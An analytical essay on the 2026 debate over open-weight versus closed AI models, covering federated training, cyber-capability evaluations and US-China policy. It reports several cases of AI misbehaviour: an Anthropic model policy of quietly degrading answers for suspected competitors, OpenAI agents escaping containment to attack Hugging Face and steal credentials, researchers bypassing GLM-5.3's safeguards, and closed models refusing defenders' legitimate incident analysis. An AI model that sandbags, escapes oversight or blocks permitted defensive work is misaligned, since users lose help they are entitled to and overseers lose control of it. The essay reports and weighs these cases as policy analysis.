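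Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and he explicitly rejects openness at all costs. But in his 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its model could quietly give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

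Konwinski proposes a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, with enough computing power to work at the frontier, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. More independent researchers could then look for dangers and correct mistakes. Unlike automatic release, a commons could also withhold a model that proved too dangerous, but Konwinski does not explain who would choose the people making that decision.

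### Training one model in several countries

LeCun concedes that open weights leave the important choices to a few developers. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," he says in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026). His remedy is Tapestry, a project he advises, in which countries and institutions would train a base model together without handing over their data, then build their own versions from it.

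The method is federated training. For example, a single weight might start at 0.50 in two copies of a model, one in India and one in Australia. Each site trains its copy on its own text, and India's weight rises to 0.58 while Australia's falls to 0.46. The sites exchange only these numbers, and both copies start the next round from the average, (0.58 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.52. A real run does this for millions or billions of weights, and the text never leaves the site that owns it.

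The average can be weighted. If India's copy counted three times as much, perhaps because India had supplied more text, the result would be (3 × 0.58 + 0.46) / 4 = 0.55. Whoever sets the weights decides how much each country's text shapes the model. Sites that train for a long time without merging can also drift so far apart that the average suits neither.

The AI Alliance reported Tapestry's first results in September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models while exchanging only weights. Halving the number of merges while keeping total training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had better hardware than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of Australia's updates. Unequal computing power therefore limited what the Indian site learned from the Australian one, which is a problem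 for a project meant to give poorer countries a say.

Further training on culturally grounded text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. For instance, a model might say on a survey that elders should have a voice in a marriage, but give a worried bride the same advice as before. This result is even more awkward for LeCun's argument, which is about the advice. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports that explicit cultural signals decline sharply in the data for the later stages of training, which do much to shape an assistant's behaviour. If that is the cause, adding local text to the base model will not be enough.

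The next round of experiments, scheduled for September to November, was meant to include more sites and close this gap. As of the end of November, the AI Alliance had posted no newer training results.

Distance is probably not Tapestry's main obstacle. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a company led by Vincent Weisser that wants to keep a few organisations from controlling advanced AI, trained a model with ten billion weights on machines across three continents. Tapestry must also get institutions with different laws, budgets and interests to agree, which is harder. In its report on Tapestry's May planning workshop, the AI Alliance (2026) names data, compute, funding and governance as the main blockers. Tapestry plans to start from an existing open-weight model and move to one of its own when it has the resources. It hopes to attempt a frontier-scale model from the summer of 2027, if it can find the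 chips and the money.

The plan also leaves maintainers to decide what goes into the shared base. Partners send in their updates, and the maintainers review them before merging, much as maintainers of open-source software do with code. Partners can keep their own versions if they dislike the outcome. They would still be in a better position than Llama's users, who had no part in training the base.

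### Who answers for a release

When a company publishes a model's weights, it decides for everyone, in Jamaica as well as the United States, that anyone may have the model, and Jamaica can't reverse that decision. LeCun objects to one company or country determining who can build on AI, but his remedy, for now, depends on companies like Meta and Moonshot choosing to release their models.

Responsibility then becomes hard to assign. If a welfare ministry tunes an open model badly and turns away people who qualify for help, voters can at least hold the ministry accountable, which they can't do with an American company. But if the fault was in the base model, the ministry may be unable to find it, and the original developer may have moved on to other work. A closed provider can correct its model for every customer at once, and a court or regulator can order it to.

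Running the model takes hardware too. Gerut (2026) notes in *‘Getting control where we can’* that Europe gets most of its AI chips from the United States. A European ministry with its own copy of a model may therefore still need Washington's permission to buy more hardware. According to Richardson (2026), in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, LeCun hopes that current spending will leave a glut of cheap hardware, as the dot-com crash did with fibre-optic cable. He also expects open platforms to win because Linux did. But volunteers could improve Linux on an ordinary computer, whereas Konwinski estimates that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars.

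### If the dangers are not overstated

LeCun's case for release depends on his view that AI is not very dangerous yet. He told the Security Council there was no evidence that current AI increased threats significantly compared with search engines and textbooks. In 2026 he called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to medieval obscurantism. He argued that having instructions for a weapon is far from having the weapon, and that defensive uses of AI tend to keep up with offensive ones.

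His forecasts explain some of this confidence. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities, probably over the next decade or two. In June 2026 he said that human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years and would need systems that understand the physical world. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build such systems, so he has a financial as well as a reputational stake in the forecast. He said language models are good at storing and repeating knowledge but can invent new things "a little bit" only in coding and mathematics.

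"A little bit" was out of date within months. By December 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. LeCun can reply that mathematics was one of his exceptions, because a computer can check a proof, and that solving such problems doesn't produce a household robot. But his other exception was coding, which includes one of the skills that security officials fear most, and a system can break into a hospital's computers without understanding the physical world.

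In October 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his explanation that the agents did what people had asked them to do, and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, one of the richest AI companies in the world failed to build an adequate sandbox. If a model of similar ability were open, thousands of people with less money and expertise would be building their own sandboxes, and LeCun gives no reason to expect them to do better.

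He told an audience in Seoul later that month that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, according to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. But anyone who has the weights can undo that tuning, and regulators can't withdraw the copies from use the way they can ground a faulty type of jet.

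LeCun's worry about a few companies filtering the world's information is still serious, and more capable assistants would make the problem worse because people would rely on them more. Someone who shares the worry but thinks he underrates the danger could ask companies to open their models only after a delay, which would preserve the defenders' head start. An assistant doesn't need the most advanced hacking abilities to explain Kenyan land law. But LeCun expects people to use whichever system is best, and if he is right, many Kenyans would choose the newer American model over the older open one.

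## The national security objections and the replies

LeCun can recommend wide release partly because he thinks people overstate the dangers of AI. Critics who put national security first disagree, and object that publishing a powerful model arms rival states, that nobody can undo the release if it goes wrong, and that the spread of Chinese models gives Beijing influence over the people who use them.

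### The Manhattan Project comparison

In March 2024 the investor Vinod Khosla publicly backed OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing. Marc Andreessen, another investor, accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source". Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, records Khosla's reply: "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He thought AI was even more serious for national security because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China that it had to win.

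Andreessen rejected the comparison with the atomic bomb because "AI isn't nukes, it's math", and said that companies of any size should be free to pursue AI. If the comparison held, he argued, the laboratories would need vetted staff, constant surveillance and armed guards. He thought they had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of their work. He called every part of this scenario absurd. Khosla agreed that the laboratories needed better security, with government help, but did not want them to slow down.

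"It's math" is a weak reply to Khosla's comparison with the atomic bomb, because the bomb was physics. A better reply is that a model that helps a missile designer also helps a pharmacist, while a bomb has only one use. History also supports secrecy less than Khosla implies. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its guards, although the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium and did not test a bomb until 1949. The closest equivalent to plutonium in AI is advanced chips, which both Amodei and Zuckerberg want to keep from China. But Khosla understated his case in one respect, because stolen bomb designs still required years of engineering, whereas anyone with the right chips can run downloaded weights immediately.

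### What Chinese military researchers made from Llama

Later that year, critics of open release got a concrete example. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They meant the result, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and inform operational decisions, and wrote that it might also help with strategic planning and command in the future.

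The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or whether the army was using the model. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the training records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train most large models. The small dataset was a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT was very good, but fine-tuning needs little data, which is why the researchers started from Meta's weights.

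Meta said that any use of Llama by the Chinese army was unauthorised. The licence prohibited military use, but Meta had few ways to enforce the ban. Days later, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. Fortune (2024) remarked that Meta was now permitting roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without its permission. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that an open model would become the worldwide standard, and that the model would be Chinese if the United States did not provide one.

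ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence won't stop an army, but weak evidence that Llama gave China a capability it would otherwise have lacked. The example matters less than it did in 2024 because the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the Chinese army gains little from an American model that trails them. It would gain a lot from the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best model, but neither company proposes to publish them. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei called open weights irrelevant to his main worry, that an authoritarian state will overtake the United States in AI. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

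### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Amodei was answering an industry campaign. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which approached the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Officials in Washington were again discussing restrictions on Chinese models when 25 companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 had signed, according to Microsoft's posting of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

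The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

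Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control. He also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. The letter is more cautious about safeguards than he suggests. It says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

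Outside researchers learn things from weights that they could not learn through a company's website, and the British government's AI Security Institute uses open models for some of its safety research. But understanding a safeguard does not stop others from removing it. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the computing cost of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars.

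The letter does not mention biology, where Amodei's argument is strongest. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Even in the best case, he says, defence would take years, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Vaccinating a country takes longer than patching software. Giving the defenders the same model would help them design a vaccine sooner, but it would not produce or deliver the doses. LeCun argues that instructions are a long way from a weapon, but how far that holds here depends on how much laboratory skill a model can supply.

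### How well open models can hack

Public evidence on cyberattacks is much better. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on the tasks and one nearly seven months older in the network. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February.

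The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten. The institutes also tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer of a closed model would get less help than these results suggest. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the models for setting off alarms.

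An attacker can repeat an attack that succeeds only once in ten attempts. If the true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so ten runs would cost about $460, which is little to pay for access to a company's network. A defender can test the network first at the same low price.

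The gap at the top of the range soon closed. On 14 August, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai considered its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, first did so.

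Fasano and his co-authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking. That seems right about building exploits, though Barry's broader estimate of the lag in October was at least six months.

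Fasano and colleagues note that during those five months, Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the best evidence for keeping the most capable models closed at first. It also shows how little time defenders get, since finding a flaw helps only if somebody then fixes it.

Attackers have already used open models in real attacks. Over several days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The reports don't show that the attack would have failed without an open model, and another serious attack in 2026 involved closed models.

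### Hugging Face's defenders

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and moved between the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that its staff first asked closed models to analyse the attack. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

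The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face didn't know at the time which models had attacked it. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quoted OpenAI's admission that the attackers included its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

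The episode supports the letter's claim about defenders, because the closed models' rules did not stop the attack but delayed the investigation. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, made a similar point about Kimi K3, saying that it had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Companies with closed models could reply that they should give verified defenders fuller access. That would help defenders who had arranged access before an attack, but they would still have to send their secrets to another company.

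Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It is also a weak argument for publishing the most advanced models immediately. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in hacking, but it was still good enough to investigate an attack by some of them. A defender needs a capable model available during an attack, and an open model released after a delay can meet that need.

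### What Amodei wants instead of a ban

In a July statement from Anthropic, Amodei says that he and the company have never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He opposes forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones, because that would be unlikely to stop criminals. He instead supports keeping powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

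The testing proposal could restrict open release more than it appears to. A closed developer can pass a test by adding filters and monitoring, which an open developer cannot rely on, so an open model might fail a test that a closed model with the same underlying abilities would pass. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If the government blocked its release, the rule might keep the most capable models closed even without singling out open weights. He answers that testing should determine whether open models carry more risk, and he points to research on training methods that might make them safer.

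Open models would also need a larger margin of safety. AISI said its tests probably slightly understated what open models could do, because it had not tried to get the best performance out of them. Users can keep improving a released model for years, so a model might pass its tests in July and become dangerous in December with better tools. Amodei admits that testing would have to cover China to be effective. He hopes Beijing would agree at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

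### Chinese models abroad

The third objection is that Chinese models could become hard to remove once American companies adopt them, even if nobody misuses them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee compared Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees warn that companies can rename a Chinese model and build it into other products, which makes it harder to find than Huawei's equipment. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

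The comparison is imperfect because a carrier depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it if Moonshot disappears. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would cut users off from later versions without disabling the copies they have. Moonshot keeps some influence through its licence. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to Kimi K3 must negotiate a separate agreement, although companies using it internally need not.

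Bias is a better reason for concern. The committees say that a company adopting a model also takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions, and LeCun would say the same of American models. The committees' remedy begins with building an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in September. The industry letter makes a similar case for American leadership. An American alternative would reduce China's influence, but it would give a Kenyan developer who objects to both countries' defaults little more say over either.

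American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models through false accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems and raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). The letter's signatories defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept targeted action against unlawful extraction. Amodei also supports targeted action. He argues that distillation lets China build better models than its chips would otherwise allow and brings it within months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Distillation is hard to prove in practice. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, advocates said that treating it as theft could restrict models that developers had built independently.

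### The ban that Washington did not impose

In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials discussed the idea again after Kimi K3 appeared, along with security warnings and limits on government purchases. By mid-October they had neither imposed a general ban nor blacklisted any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, and Americans could still download its models.

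In November officials were considering a milder measure that might require companies to declare on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. At the start of December Americans could still legally use Chinese open-weight models.

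The government restricted access to chips instead. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to get round the ban on importing the chips. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

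This is close to what Amodei asked for, and it doesn't restrict published weights. But slowing Chinese laboratories also slows the supply of open models to everyone else. A hospital in Jakarta that runs Kimi would wait longer for a better open model because of a decision made in Washington, unless American or European companies released one.

### Who profits from each position

Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition". LeCun had similarly said in 2024 that some people were lobbying hard to ban or limit open-source AI in the name of military or economic security. Benzinga reported that he also argued Khosla could profit from closed AI. Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. Amodei acknowledged in July that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

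The letter's supporters have interests too. Open models create customers for Nvidia's chips, while several of the largest closed developers are trying to rely less on Nvidia. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. DoorDash, which signed the letter, was one of three companies that the House committees investigated over their use of Chinese models.

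These interests explain who joined the argument better than they explain every position in it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, signed the letter after first staying out. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear government control over which models it can sell. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models even though it would help his company. Almost any of these choices could be given a selfish reason, so motive is a poor guide to who is right about pandemics or stolen credentials.

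Each side's motives are still a good reason to check its evidence. Anthropic benefits if customers fear GLM-5.3, but government testers in the United States and Japan also found it unusually capable. The letter offers no comparable evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face case supports part of that claim, but it is one incident, and the account comes from a company whose business is hosting open models.
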